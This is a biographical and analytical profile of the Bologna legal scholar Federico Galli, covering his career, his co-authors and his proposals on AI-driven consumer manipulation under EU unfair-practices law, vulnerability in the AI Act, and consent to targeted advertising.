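# Federico Galli: legal scholar of AI and consumer law at the University of Bologna

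## Who is Federico Galli, and how did he come to study AI and law?

Federico Galli is an Italian legal scholar at the University of Bologna. He works on two subjects that different people usually study: how European Union law should treat businesses that use AI to sell to consumers, and how lawyers can use AI to analyse court decisions and legislation. Both fall under what Italian universities call legal informatics, the study of computing applied to law, which they teach together with the law of computing. *Digital technologies and the law* (2024), a textbook by his Bologna colleague Giuseppe Contissa, follows the same division, covering computer science for lawyers in the first half and data protection, platforms and liability in the second.

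Galli has written most of his work with co-authors. Galli (2026) lists 60 publications in his English-language CV of 8 May 2026, and he wrote 17 of them alone.

### Training

Galli studied law at Bologna from September 2012 to September 2017 and graduated with full marks and honours. In November 2017 he began a doctorate there in Law, Science and Technology. Under an agreement with the University of Luxembourg, a single thesis earned him both that degree and one in computer science from Luxembourg.

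He took a while to settle on a topic. A month into his doctorate, he spoke about algorithmic fairness and EU law at JURIX, an annual conference on legal knowledge systems. His first article, in 2018, was on contract law and dealt with the nullity of clauses that hotel-booking sites use to stop hotels from offering better terms elsewhere. In June of that year he was a guest at a Florence workshop of ARTSY, a project on consumer law and AI, and he later modelled his own method on the project's guidelines. By February 2019 he was lecturing in Luxembourg on AI-driven personalised advertising under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD), the 2005 EU law against unfair selling, which remained the subject of his thesis.

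Galli wrote part of his doctoral thesis away from Bologna. He was in the University of Luxembourg's computer science department from November 2018 to March 2019, and in April 2019 he moved to the law department of the European University Institute (EUI), a postgraduate university outside Florence. His English CV lists June as the end of that stay, but the Italian version of the same date (Galli, 2026) lists July. Both versions list December 2020, when the research was complete, as the end of the doctorate, but he defended the thesis on 28 May 2021 in Esch-sur-Alzette, Luxembourg. Hans-Wolfgang Micklitz, a consumer lawyer at the EUI, chaired the jury of six.

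Two of the six were his supervisors, Giovanni Sartor for law and Christoph Schommer for computer science. In the acknowledgements of his thesis, *Algorithmic Business and EU Law on Fair Trading*, Galli (2021) thanks Sartor for introducing him to new research fields and Schommer for helping him understand AI better. Their influence shows in the order of the chapters. A technical chapter covers machine learning, language processing and computer vision, and the next four cover what marketers do with them. The legal part begins on page 191 of about 300. Galli uses this order because he thinks lawyers too often discuss AI as one technology with one set of problems, when its effects depend on who uses which technique and for what purpose.

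In the thesis, however, Galli explains the computing but does no experiments. He describes his method as desk research. He compared trade reports, newspaper articles and marketing blogs with the scientific literature, and he admits that the hype around AI sometimes makes it hard to tell what companies can do with it. His account of marketing practice is therefore only as reliable as those sources. He worked on actual software later, as part of teams.

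### Posts

In February 2021, three months before the defence, Galli became a postdoctoral fellow at CIRSFID-ALMA AI, Bologna's centre for legal philosophy, legal informatics and computer law. The university's short biography of him places the centre within its institute for human-centred AI. He stayed until January 2022, then spent three months as a research associate on an aviation project at the EUI and four as a postdoctoral fellow at the University of Urbino, where he has been adjunct professor of data protection law since September 2022. He returned to the EUI as a contract researcher in October 2023. His English CV gives February 2026 as the end of that contract, while his Italian CV gives no end date. The English entry is more specific and probably the updated one.

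He has held his main post, at Bologna's Department of Legal Studies, since November 2022. The university calls it "junior assistant professor" in English and *ricercatore a tempo determinato* (fixed-term researcher) of type a in Italian. People in this grade both teach and do research. Their contract normally lasts three years, with one possible extension of two, and does not turn into a permanent chair.

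Galli also holds the national qualification for associate professor in his sector, philosophy of law, which the commission granted unanimously. The qualification made him eligible for such a post, but a candidate must still win a university's own competition. Under an amendment in the Gazzetta Ufficiale (2026), Italy's official gazette, of 24 July 2026, a board of five professors judges that competition. Francesca Lagioia, a colleague who is now an associate professor, obtained her qualification in November 2020 but was still an assistant professor three years later, according to her CV (Lagioia, 2023).

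There is no sign that he has moved since his May CV. The University of Bologna's page *Federico Galli* still lists him as a junior assistant professor and shows lessons until 20 November 2026.

### The people he works with

Giovanni Sartor has played the largest part in Galli's career. He is full professor of philosophy of law and legal informatics at Bologna. Although he is the lawyer of the two supervisors, he has also worked on AI: he wrote his own doctorate, in 1987, on representing knowledge in legal applications of AI, according to the University of Bologna's page *Giovanni Sartor*. He is also a part-time professor at the European University Institute (EUI) and, according to its page *Giovanni Sartor*, leads CompuLaw, a project on computable law funded by the European Research Council. Of the eleven research projects in Galli's CV, Sartor led or co-led six and headed the EUI's share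 of a seventh. Both men are named on 18 of the 60 publications.

Galli's English and Italian CVs differ by a year on when he joined several of these projects. For ADELE, on the analysis of court decisions, the English CV lists February 2021 and the Italian one February 2022. The earlier date fits better because his Bologna fellowship began that month. For PRODIGIT, on tax judgments, the English CV lists April 2023 and the Italian one April 2022.

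Lagioia earned the same Bologna doctorate in 2016, five years before Galli. The University of Bologna's page *Francesca Lagioia* lists her as an associate professor in legal informatics, AI and law, and ethics for AI. She also holds a part-time chair at the EUI, and her interests include consumer law and algorithmic fairness. She, Sartor and Galli wrote a study of targeted advertising for the European Parliament in 2021 and an article on consent to targeted advertising in 2022.

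After Sartor, Galli's most frequent co-author is Contissa, with 17 joint items. Contissa is also an associate professor at Bologna, and his university page, *Giuseppe Contissa*, lists his fields as computable models of legal reasoning and liability for automated systems such as air traffic control. Together, he and Galli have written mostly about the EU's AI Act and disinformation.

Galileo Sartor, not to be confused with Giovanni, works at Swansea University. The University of Bologna's list of his works includes several papers on Logical English, a way of writing rules that people can read and computers can run. He wrote a 2024 chapter with Galli on the mismatch between data protection law and behavioural advertising, which targets people based on their observed behaviour. They also co-wrote *Lost in EU Regulation?* (Dal Pont, Galli and colleagues, 2025), which used large language models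 to pick out the duties in three EU laws, and *Approaching the AI Act... with AI* (Galli, Dal Pont and colleagues, 2026), which did the same in more depth for one of those laws.

Monica Palmirani, full professor of computer science and law, came to the field from mathematics, according to her University of Bologna biography. She coordinated the doctoral programme when Galli was in it and sat on his jury. The IAAIL (2023), the international association for AI and law, names her as the programme's director; she was the association's president at the time. In 2026 she edited a textbook on digital law, *Il diritto digitale*, with Giovanni Sartor, Galli and Salvatore Sapienza.

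Galli's work at Urbino has been with Licia Califano, a professor of data protection there. He gave ten hours of lectures in her course in 2021–22. With Califano and Valentina Fiorillo, he wrote a book on data protection as a fundamental right (2023), contributing the chapters on accountability and on the rights of the people whose data others hold. He also took part in DAFNE, an Italian project led by Califano on the democratic governance of automated systems that detect fake news.

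### Teaching and ethics advice

Since 2022 Galli has taught "Coding for Lawyers", a ten-hour course at Bologna. The university lists a second module under Contissa's name. Galli reports knowing Python, JavaScript and basic Prolog, a logic programming language with a long history in legal AI. His longest course, at 54 hours, is on data protection at Urbino. At Bologna he also teaches legal informatics to law students and, since 2025, a course on ethics, law and AI to genomics undergraduates. He also lectures to future data protection officers, and since 2023 he has run a workshop on computer law at a technical school in Pistoia.

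Galli also works as an independent ethics adviser to EU-funded research projects. He has advised three so far: R3-MYDAS since January 2024, JUSTLA since January 2025 and METWEEN since September 2025. He describes his remit as privacy and data protection, AI, and the social impact of research. Since July 2024 he has also sat on the University of Bologna's working group on AI, as an expert on the ethics and regulation of its use in the university. In 2022 he belonged to an expert group for a European Commission study of unfair practices online.

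### Five EU laws

Nearly everything Galli writes concerns one or more of five EU laws. The oldest, the UCPD, bans misleading, aggressive and otherwise unfair conduct by businesses towards consumers. Galli explains that it applies across trades and covers the whole relationship between business and consumer, from the first advertisement until after the purchase. Its general clause forbids practices that fall short of professional diligence and distort consumers' economic behaviour. Many scholars hope to extend the law to AI because this clause is worded so openly.

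The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, governs when and how organisations may process personal data. Organisations need a legal ground, such as the person's consent or the performance of a contract. People's rights include seeing their data, correcting it and, in some cases, having it erased.

Two regulations of 2022 deal with online platforms. The Digital Services Act (DSA) sets the duties of online intermediaries. For instance, a platform that removes a user's post must give reasons, and the largest platforms must assess and reduce the risks their services create for society. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is closer to competition law and covers only the most powerful companies, called gatekeepers. For example, a gatekeeper may not combine personal data from its different services without the user's consent, or rank its own products above those of rivals.

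The 2024 AI Act bans some uses of AI and sets duties for other uses according to their risk. Specchio and Sandon (2026), two practitioners at the firm Rödl, describe it in *AI Act* as the first comprehensive framework for the technology, with duties that start to apply in stages. Galli and colleagues extracted 729 obligations from it, 136 of which fall on the European Commission.

In his thesis, Galli predicted that there would be "no Artificial Intelligence Act" to regulate the whole phenomenon from the top, because targeted advertising, self-driving cars and autonomous weapons have too little in common. By July 2021, two months after defending the thesis, he was giving a talk on the European Commission's proposal for such an act. His prediction was wrong, but his reasoning held up better, since the Act grades many AI systems by how people use them.

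### What he has published

Galli first worked on consumer law and advertising, the subject of most of his solo publications, including a 2022 book, *Algorithmic Marketing and EU Law on Unfair Commercial Practices*. He took up the automated analysis of legal texts with the Bologna projects after 2021. Most of his conference papers, many with six or more authors, are on this topic, as is his second solo book, published in 2025. Data protection connects the two areas, both as law that advertisers must follow and as the subject he teaches.

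Galli has also written about platform work. In 2021, he and Francesco Godano wrote about Frank, the algorithm the delivery company Deliveroo used to give riders access to shifts, and the discrimination in its conditions. In 2023, he alone published an article on reputation scores and the right to an explanation. He and Alessia Fidelangeli have written two articles on AI in tax law (2021 and 2022). He and Pier Giorgio Chiara wrote about impact assessments in EU digital policy (2024), in which an organisation examines the likely harm of a system. He and Contissa have written about "augmented disinformation" and how the DSA and the AI Act divide responsibility for governing it (2025), a topic that follows from his earlier work on content moderation with Andrea Loreggia and Giovanni Sartor.

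No title in the May 2026 list concerns loss of human control over advanced AI. The closest is a conference paper by Contissa and Galli (2025) on human–machine interaction in the AI Act. It originated at a congress in Trento where Galli spoke on human oversight, the Act's requirement that people supervise high-risk systems while they are in use.

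## How does he think EU law should deal with AI that manipulates consumers?

Galli thinks the wording of the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD) is open enough to cover manipulation by AI, but that courts and regulators apply it with the wrong consumer in mind, asking whether a reasonably careful shopper would have resisted the practice. He thinks they should look at how the seller built the system that chose the message, and over the years he has wanted to put more of the burden on the seller.

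### Two ways AI can manipulate

In *AI and consumer manipulation* (2020), Galli takes his definition of manipulation from the American jurist Cass Sunstein: an influence is manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage a person's capacity for reflective choice. For Sunstein, manipulation gets worse as the motive becomes more self-interested and the attempt more successful. Galli accepts that a company's wish for profit is weak evidence of such a motive, since an advertisement can serve both seller and buyer. He finds a self-interested motive when a system could favour either the company's interest or the consumer's and favours the company's, for example by showing a paid video instead of a free one.

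Galli argues that AI raises the risk of manipulation partly through prediction. He cites research in which software inferred people's personality, intelligence and aversion to risk from their social media profiles and writing, and their mood, attention and stress from speech, text and video. A business can use such estimates to choose the product, price, page layout or contract terms that each person sees.

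The other mechanism is reinforcement learning, in which software learns from people's reactions. The company sets a goal, such as a click, and the software tries different messages and adjusts them according to who responds. The company need not know much about its customers beforehand, because the software learns about them by trial and error. Galli considers this a change in the nature of marketing and calls the result "an act of behavioural engineering". That goes further than his evidence. He cites two web articles for practitioners to support his claim that marketers increasingly use the technique, and improving a system's results falls far short of producing behaviour at will.

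### A worked example

Suppose a shop sells a skincare subscription for €20 a month. Version A of its advertisement lists the contents and the price. Version B gives the same facts under the line "You've had a long day. Treat yourself." The software shows each version to 1,000 people.

| Time of viewing | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Before 11 pm | 15 clicks from 750 views (2%) | 15 clicks from 750 views (2%) |
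| After 11 pm | 5 clicks from 250 views (2%) | 15 clicks from 250 views (6%) |
| All views | 20 clicks from 1,000 views (2%) | 30 clicks from 1,000 views (3%) |

Before 11 pm the versions do equally well, so all of B's advantage comes from people who are online late. The software therefore starts showing B to nine in ten late visitors and A to the rest, in case the early result was luck. If the click rates hold, the next 1,000 late visitors will produce 56 clicks, compared with 40 under an even split.

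Nobody at the shop decided to target tired people. The data record the hour, the version and the click, but not tiredness, and the software would have done the same if the customers had been lonely or drunk instead. In his thesis, Galli draws on the legal scholar Lauren Willis to discuss a similar case. A system learns that customers with a certain typing pattern are more likely to buy on credit, but it has no data showing that those customers are drunk. Galli calls such systems amoral because they find whatever works for the goal they were given.

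### The example under the UCPD

To apply the general clause to version B, a regulator would have to show that the shop fell short of professional diligence and that version B materially distorted the average consumer's behaviour, or was likely to. The prevailing reading of the Directive does not require intent, so the shop could not defend itself by saying it meant no harm. The diligence and distortion requirements are harder to apply.

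Professional diligence is the skill and care that consumers may reasonably expect of a trader, in line with honest market practice or good faith. Galli complains that lawyers have done little to work out what this requires. A regulator could argue that an honest trader does not time its offers to consumers' moments of weakness. In the thesis, Galli cites a survey by Andrew McStay in which half of the UK respondents were "not OK" with emotion-detecting technologies in any form, which suggests that consumers expect some restraint. The shop could reply that advertisers have always chosen when to show their ads.

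A practice materially distorts behaviour only if it appreciably impairs the consumer's ability to make an informed decision, and so leads her to a decision she would not otherwise have taken. A click probably counts as a decision, because the European Commission's guidance includes clicking through a website as a result of a commercial offer. It is harder to establish what the customer would have done without the practice. Galli imagines a consumer, Jane, who buys garden plants and then sees an advertisement for organic cosmetics because the software has found that the two purchases go together. She spends €20, and no judge can tell whether she would have bought the cosmetics anyway. The same is true of any one late-night customer of the skincare shop. The effect on the group can be measured, however, because the shop's own test showed four extra clicks per hundred views.

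The case then probably fails under the average-consumer test, because a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person reads the price and is not swayed by the slogan. The Directive's preamble also allows ordinary advertising that influences people without impairing their ability to make an informed decision. Version B is therefore lawful on a conventional reading.

A regulator could try the ban on aggressive practices instead. One form of aggression is undue influence, which means exploiting a position of power to apply pressure in a way that significantly limits the consumer's ability to make an informed decision. In Galli's view, the seller's power comes from its data and its control over what the customer sees. Pressure is harder to establish, because Eliza Mik and Anne-Lise Sibony, two legal scholars he cites, think the concept does not cover soft influence of this kind.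 He replies that the Directive leaves "pressure" undefined and that the word's ordinary meaning includes strong persuasion.

The case law he discusses gives his argument limited support. In *Orange Polska*, customers had to decide on a telephone contract while a courier waited. The EU Court of Justice held that the courier's presence was not enough to make the practice aggressive. It required additional conduct, such as hurrying the customer, that would make her uncomfortable and confuse her thinking. In *Purely Creative*, on false prize notices, the Court accepted that a practice can be aggressive because it exploits a psychological effect. Version B involves neither a courier nor a false prize. Galli concludes that the present rule is too unclear, and suggests adding particular algorithmic practices to the Directive's blacklist of practices that are always unfair.

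### Why he thinks the test fails

He mainly objects to the assumption that consumers are rational. Behavioural economists have found that people rely on habits and rules of thumb, and a seller with enough data can estimate how each customer departs from careful reasoning. The Court has come slightly closer to his view. In *Teekanne*, the packet of a fruit tea showed raspberries and vanilla flowers, although the tea contained neither. The Court held that an accurate list of ingredients may not correct a misleading impression, even for an average consumer.

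The Directive has a second standard, for groups who are particularly vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity. The group must be clearly identifiable, and the trader must have been able to foresee the effect on it. People who shop after 11 pm do not meet this standard, even though a customer may be more easily swayed then than earlier in the day. Galli argues that sellers can now make people vulnerable as well as find those who already are. Harm also differs from person to person when each one gets a different message, so asking how an advertisement would affect the average consumer does not show how it affected the person who received it.

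He adds that personalised manipulation is hard to police. Often only the recipient sees a personalised advertisement, so officials can't inspect it as easily as a billboard, and she may not notice that it exploited her. Even if she does, a loss of €20 is seldom worth a complaint. Companies keep their algorithms secret, few consumers could understand them, and some machine-learning systems are hard for anyone to interpret. Small individual losses can therefore add up without anyone acting on them.

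### What he took from the DETOUR bill

Galli took his remedies from the DETOUR bill, which two US senators published in April 2019. The bill would have stopped large platforms from designing interfaces that impair users' choices to obtain their consent or data. It would also have barred them from sorting users into groups for behavioural experiments without informed consent. At least every 90 days, platforms would have had to tell users and the public about experiments meant to increase engagement or sales. An internal board would have had to approve the experiments. Associations of platforms could have registered as standards bodies and written guidelines, for instance on default settings that protect users' choices.

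He expected the bill to take a long time to be adopted, if it ever was, but he took two ideas from it. The first is that the law should stop companies from keeping their experiments secret, either by making them publish the results or by giving a public body access. The second is co-regulation, in which legislators set general prohibitions and industry bodies write the technical standards under an independent authority.

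Disclosure would help in the skincare case. An official who saw click rates of 2% and 6% would know to ask what happens after 11 pm, and would have the comparison required for the distortion test. But Galli was unsure whether the bill's definition of an experiment covered reinforcement learning, in which testing never stops. The bill would also have let the standards bodies approve minor changes of style, layout or text, which might include version B because it changes the text.

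Galli also thinks that informing consumers is not enough. A 2019 EU reform, the Omnibus Directive, made online marketplaces explain how they rank offers and made sellers reveal when an algorithm has personalised a price. Galli called this partial protection, because the practice may continue once the seller has disclosed it. In the thesis, he even argues that consumers cannot understand the systems they face, whatever they are told. He still wants the information published for competitors, researchers and consumer groups. He accepts that such documents could run to hundreds of pages, but says authorities and civil society can use software to screen them.

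### From vulnerable groups to digital vulnerability

In 2020 Galli criticised the Directive's list of vulnerable groups as too short. In the thesis, he argues instead that lists are the wrong approach, because every consumer who deals with an algorithmic seller is vulnerable to some degree. He writes that "vulnerabilities are the product of digital consumer markets", meaning that sellers' systems continually search for whatever makes a person respond. He returned to this idea of digital vulnerability in his 2022 book.

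Others had the idea before him. He relies heavily on the American scholar Ryan Calo, who suggested that a firm could count the decisions a customer makes on her phone and approach her when she is most worn out. A 2016 study for the European Commission had already treated vulnerability as depending on a person's situation and the market, as well as on age or health. Natali Helberger, Hans-Wolfgang Micklitz (who chaired Galli's doctoral jury) and two colleagues published an article on digital vulnerability in 2021.

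Galli concludes his thesis with two proposals, whose details he leaves to later research. Legislators might reverse the burden of proof, so that traders would have to show that their algorithmic environments are fair. They might also define professional diligence in terms of risk, as the GDPR does for data processing, and require traders to take technical and organisational precautions against manipulation. The skincare shop would then have to consider what its software might learn before launching it, and perhaps prevent it from using the time of day.

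Galli reports some of the serious objections to a broad concept of vulnerability. The political theorist Alyson Cole objects that a concept covering everybody obscures the needs of particular groups and makes it harder to challenge the inequalities between them. Suraj Commuri and Ahmet Ekici accept that vulnerability can come and go, but point out that policy-makers need to be able to target well-defined groups. Galli answers that everyone is vulnerable in different degrees, depending on personal traits, biases and emotions. This answers Cole's objection in principle, but a court would still need some way to measure how vulnerable a person is. Reversing the burden of proof also has a drawback, since the burden would fall even on a shop whose test finds only that people prefer a green button.

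### Can the AI Act cover it?

In 2024 Galli applied the argument to the AI Act in *The Many Meanings of Vulnerability in the AI Act*, written with Claudio Novelli, then a postdoctoral researcher at Bologna. Galli and Novelli (2024) count 19 uses of the word "vulnerability" in the Act and find no definition. In some places it refers to a trait of certain people, such as their age, and in others to an imbalance of power, such as that between a migrant and a border authority. They think the Act leaves out another meaning, the vulnerability that arises, to some degree, whenever a person interacts with an AI system.

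In the sections he wrote on this point, Galli lists five features that affect the degree: the system's purpose, where people use it, its autonomy, how it communicates and its appearance. For example, a chatbot that offers emotional support may lead a user to depend on it and neglect other people. A voice assistant at home creates a more intimate relationship than a tool at work.

He then argues that this could count under Article 5(1)(b) of the Act, which bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation". The ban applies only if the system has the aim or effect of materially distorting a person's behaviour in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Galli draws on the social psychologists Michael Argyle, Adrian Furnham and Jean Ann Graham, who analysed social situations in terms of goals, rules, roles,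 settings and language, among other features. A conversation with a chatbot has most of these features. The user has a goal, the system acts as adviser or companion, and the exchange takes place in a designed setting. He concludes that such an interaction can itself be a "specific social situation".

The reading is ingenious, but it probably stretches the text too far. Recital 29, part of the Act's preamble, gives people living in extreme poverty and ethnic or religious minorities as examples of people in such a situation. Both examples concern a person's position in society, whereas Argyle and his colleagues used the same words to describe encounters. If every exchange with an AI system qualified, the word "specific" would exclude nothing, and there would be little reason to mention age and disability separately. Article 5 is also an outright ban, so companies need to know beforehand what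 falls under it.

A narrower version is easier to defend. The recital's examples leave it unclear whether a temporary condition can count, and Galli and Novelli ask about recent migration and short-term financial crises. Even on Galli's broad reading, the requirement of significant harm would exclude most cases. The skincare advertisement would fall far short of that requirement, but a companion chatbot that led an isolated user into heavy debt might meet it.

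### Does hidden influence work?

All of this matters less if covert AI influence has little effect. The clearest commercial evidence in Galli's sources concerns concealment. Galli and Novelli cite a 2019 study by Xueming Luo and colleagues, who found that chatbots sold as well as proficient workers, and four times as well as inexperienced ones, when they did not disclose that they were machines. Telling customers before the conversation cut purchase rates by more than 79.7%. Hiding that the seller is a machine can therefore greatly affect sales, but the study did not test whether AI can find and exploit a customer's weak moment. Galli also cites experiments by Sandra Matz and colleagues as evidence that matching an offer to someone's personality can make them happier, so successful personalisation need not be harmful.

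Hidden influence can be profitable even when it is weak, however. In the skincare example, version B's overall click rate is only one percentage point higher, but that is a 50% increase in clicks. Galli's more modest claim, that algorithmic marketing slightly harms very many people, requires effects no larger than this, though they would have to be far larger to justify his talk of engineered behaviour.

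### The Digital Fairness Act

In his thesis, Galli hoped for a reform of the UCPD in 2022. The Commission proposed one on 11 November 2026. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the proposal would replace the UCPD with a regulation that keeps its substance but applies directly in every member state. A new chapter would add nearly twenty fairly specific duties. The Parliament and the Council have not yet taken positions, so the UCPD remains in force.

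The proposal covers some of what Galli wanted covered. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) discuss the proposal's ban on dark patterns (interfaces designed to steer users into choices they would not otherwise make) and its rules on addictive design. Sibony is the scholar who doubted that undue influence could cover soft persuasion. She and her co-authors see significant advances, but leave open whether the text protects consumers well enough against AI agents and personalised prices. If the old Directive's substance carries over unchanged, courts will still have to decide what counts as pressure and whether the average consumer would have resisted it.

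## What did he, Sartor and Lagioia propose on consent to targeted advertising?

Galli, Giovanni Sartor and Francesca Lagioia proposed that the EU should make tracking easier to refuse, and that in some cases even freely given consent to it should have no legal effect. They think clearer information will not be enough, because most people will keep clicking "accept" as long as that is the quickest way to reach a service.

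They first argued this in *Regulating targeted and behavioural advertising in digital services*, a September 2021 study for the European Parliament's Committee on Legal Affairs. Sartor led the study, and all three signed all of it. The DSA and DMA were still drafts, and Sartor, Lagioia and Galli (2021) suggested wording for them.

### From a page view to an auction

Behavioural advertising starts with tracking. When a reader opens a news site, the site may store a cookie, a small text file with an identifier, in her browser. A first-party cookie lets the site recognise her when she returns. A third-party cookie belongs to another company, often an advertising network, which has placed a banner or an invisible image on many sites. Whenever she opens one of those sites, her browser sends the identifier to the company, which can then link her visits. Sartor and colleagues cite a survey of nearly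 500 websites by EU data protection authorities, in which 70% of the cookies came from third parties.

Deleting cookies may not help her, because a company can also recognise a device by its combination of operating system, browser settings and IP address, a technique called fingerprinting. Unusual privacy plug-ins even make the device easier to recognise.

Companies then build a profile from what she has typed in, what they have observed and what their software infers from both. They may add data from brokers. The study cites research that found Facebook had labelled 73% of its EU users with sensitive interests.

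Advertisers use the profile when they bid to show her an advertisement. In the study's example, a sports shop recognises someone who put tennis shoes in her basket but didn't buy them. When she opens another site, an advertising exchange requests bids on the space beside the text. Buying platforms look up her data, and the shop may bid more than its rivals because it hopes to win her back. If it wins, its advertisement typically appears within 100 milliseconds of her opening the page, and a tracker records whether she clicks.

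### Why they think consent fails

Under the GDPR, consent must be free, specific, informed and unambiguous. Galli, Sartor and Lagioia find problems with consent at every stage of targeted advertising. During tracking, some sites make users accept all cookies or leave, and others hide the option to refuse, so their choice is hardly free. Users cannot be well informed about their profiles because they do not know what the software will infer. They also cannot give specific consent to the ad auction, because the site asks them to agree to processing by companies it does not name.

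The GDPR is least clear about whether a company can require consent in exchange for a service. Parliament wanted to forbid companies from making a service conditional on consent to unnecessary processing, but the Council refused. The compromise, in Article 7(4), requires courts to take "utmost account" of such a condition. Galli, Sartor and Lagioia read this as a presumption that the consent is not free, which a company can try to rebut. Their example is the *Washington Post*, which offered European readers a few free articles with tracking, a basic subscription, also with tracking, and a more expensive "Premium EU" subscription without it.

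Their most interesting argument starts from the GDPR rule that an organisation may process data without consent if it has a legitimate interest that the person's own interests do not outweigh. Suppose tracking fails this test because it harms people more than it benefits the company. Someone might still agree to it because she likes personalised suggestions, and so benefits from the tracking itself. But if she agrees only to get into the site, they think she probably misunderstood the bargain, badly needed the service or faced a company powerful enough to impose its terms. A clearer consent banner helps only with misunderstanding. The argument's weakness is that someone other than the user has to weigh the harm, and a user who does not mind tracking may weigh it differently.

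They also use the philosopher Debra Satz's account of "noxious markets", in which people understand too little or have too little bargaining power, and the results are extremely harmful to them or to society. Online advertising fits the first part of this description well, but the harm to individuals fits less well, since Satz's examples include destitution and slavery, while the study mostly describes overspending, gambling and regret. The study's argument is stronger for harm to society, such as the manipulation of elections.

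Galli, Sartor and Lagioia write that most people, including themselves, accept nearly all tracking requests.

### Making consent freer

Galli, Sartor and Lagioia's first proposal is to treat data as payment whenever a service depends on consent to unnecessary processing. Lawyers call such payment counter-performance, meaning what one party to a contract gives in return. Contract and consumer law would then protect someone who pays with data as fully as someone who pays with money. The consent would still have to be valid under data protection law, so not every such exchange would be lawful.

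Galli, Sartor and Lagioia would also make refusal the default, and a site would save a refusal instead of asking again at each visit. Every platform would use the same short menu, with options such as no tracking, no third-party tracking and no sale of data. They concede that people may still change the default if using the whole service requires it.

They also want public funding for software that makes these choices for users. It could learn a user's preferences, as a spam filter does, or check whether a company's practice matches its privacy policy. They admit that efficient software of this kind did not yet exist, and that people might set it to accept everything. Organisations might also bargain for many users at once, but poorer people might then sell as much data as they could.

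Finally, authorities could review whether a company takes too much data for what it provides. But EU law on unfair contract terms normally excludes the price from such reviews, so the study proposes to state clearly that this exception does not cover data.

### Five cases in which consent would not count

The other half of the plan takes away the legal effect of consent to targeted advertising in five cases, each broader than the last:

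1. The advertising is political.
2. The processing is too risky or too hard for people to control, as with third-party cookies, real-time auctions and sensitive data.
3. Consent is a condition of using a fundamental service, which includes search engines and social networks with a near-monopoly.
4. Consent is a condition of using any service.
5. People give consent in return for any benefit, such as a coupon or a lottery entry.

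Galli, Sartor and Lagioia call the first three restrictions "undisputable". They leave it to democratic institutions to decide whether the benefits of the other two outweigh the drawbacks.

"Undisputable" is too strong, since they themselves list objections to all three. They also write that even their strictest measures would limit only what people can trade their consent for, not what they can consent to. That is true of the last three cases, in which someone who likes personalised advertising could still ask for it. But in the second case, real-time auctions would be unlawful even for a person who understood them and wanted to take part. The claim also conflicts with the first case, where the proposed rule bans behavioural targeting in political advertising outright, although a footnote leaves people free to ask for targeted political messages.

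### The minimum-wage analogy

Galli, Sartor and Lagioia accept that these restrictions have "a paternalistic flavour", but defend them by comparing them to a minimum wage. A minimum wage forbids some contracts that a low-paid worker would have signed, but she may be better off because her employer can no longer offer her the worst ones.

Whether this works for advertising depends on the company's finances. Suppose a news site costs €1 per reader a month to run, and earns €1.50 from behavioural advertising or €1.20 from contextual advertising, which is based only on the page's content. If the law bars the site from requiring tracking, readers keep the service and the owner makes less profit. But if contextual advertising brings in only €0.80, the owner must charge readers, cut costs or close. A reader who did not mind the tracking is then worse off, like a worker whose employer will not hire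 at the minimum wage.

The analogy is therefore a much better argument for restricting a dominant platform with profit to spare than for restricting a struggling local newspaper. This is a good reason to separate the third case from the fourth, as Galli, Sartor and Lagioia do.

They give a better reply to the charge of paternalism elsewhere in the study. A company can draw conclusions about people who refused consent by using data from similar people who gave it. Political targeting can also affect public debate for everyone. Restrictions that protect other people are not paternalistic, even if they also protect the person who consented.

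### The costs, and the industry's case

Galli, Sartor and Lagioia acknowledge several drawbacks. Some people would have to pay for services they now get free, and others would lose discounts that matter to them. Limits on political targeting would reduce the flow of political information. Newspapers and other small businesses could lose revenue, although Galli and his co-authors think these businesses might also compete more easily if large platforms no longer had the advantage of holding so much personal data.

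The industry's case starts from advertising's role in paying for much of what people use online. In *Regulating data processing for digital advertising*, Bania (2025) writes that advertising funds almost everything people read, hear and watch there, though she also sees problems with how companies extract the data. *The Future of Ads Regulation in the EU* (2025), an article by the commercial law firm Clifford Chance, argues that EU law already protects people robustly and that more legislation could hinder innovation and investment.

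In their 2022 article, the three authors cite an estimate that European spending on online advertising rose from €7.6 billion in 2006 to €64.8 billion in 2019. The estimate comes from IAB Europe, the industry's trade association, and covers all online advertising, including the contextual kind that the proposals would leave alone. To judge the fourth and fifth cases, legislators would need to know how much more behavioural advertising earns than contextual advertising. On this, the study says only that revenues "could possibly be affected".

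### What the later work added

*Consent to Targeted Advertising* (Galli, Lagioia and Sartor, 2022) shortens the study and strengthens its account of why people cannot give informed consent. Companies now update their software continually, so even an expert cannot predict how they will use her data. Consent banners also appear just when people want to read something else. The article cites an estimate that reading the privacy policies of every site a person visits would take eight hours a day for 76 days a year.

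In the article, Galli, Sartor and Lagioia also move closer to Galli's work on manipulation by calling for a ban on dark patterns and for using unfair-practices law against psychological profiling that exploits people's vulnerabilities. They are more doubtful about reviewing the fairness of data exchanges, because they now treat the exception for prices as an obstacle. They no longer call any restriction undisputable. For the fourth case they find "compelling arguments" but still leave the decision to democratic institutions.

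After his 2024 chapter with Galileo Sartor on behavioural advertising, Galli wrote his own chapter on how well EU law protects individual autonomy. *Individual Autonomy in AdTech* (Galli, 2025; dated 2026 in his CV) distinguishes four approaches, which are consent; transparency and control over how advertisers match messages to profiles; risk management; and limits on exploiting people's data and the interfaces they use. Galli finds that their effectiveness varies and warns that leaving protection to platforms and regulators may turn users into passive subjects. The same concern applies to the study's five cases, in which the law protects people by disregarding their choices.

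### How the law compares

The EU has since adopted rules that resemble several of the proposals, usually in a weaker form or for fewer companies.

| Proposal in the 2021 study | EU law since then |
|---|---|
| Platforms may not use profiles to recommend content unless the user opts in | Under the DSA, very large platforms must offer an option without profiling, but it need not be the default |
| All platforms use one standard consent menu | No common menu; the DSA bans deceptive platform design where the GDPR and unfair-practices law do not already apply |
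| Users can see, correct and delete their profiles | The GDPR gives general rights over personal data; the DSA adds a duty to explain the main criteria behind recommendations |
| Platforms reduce the risk of manipulation and warn users about it | Very large platforms must assess and reduce risks to society, with no duty to warn each user |
| Authorities can review the fairness of paying with data | Neither the DSA nor the DMA provides for this |
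| No behavioural targeting in political advertising | A 2024 regulation allows targeting with separate, explicit consent, but not profiling with sensitive data |
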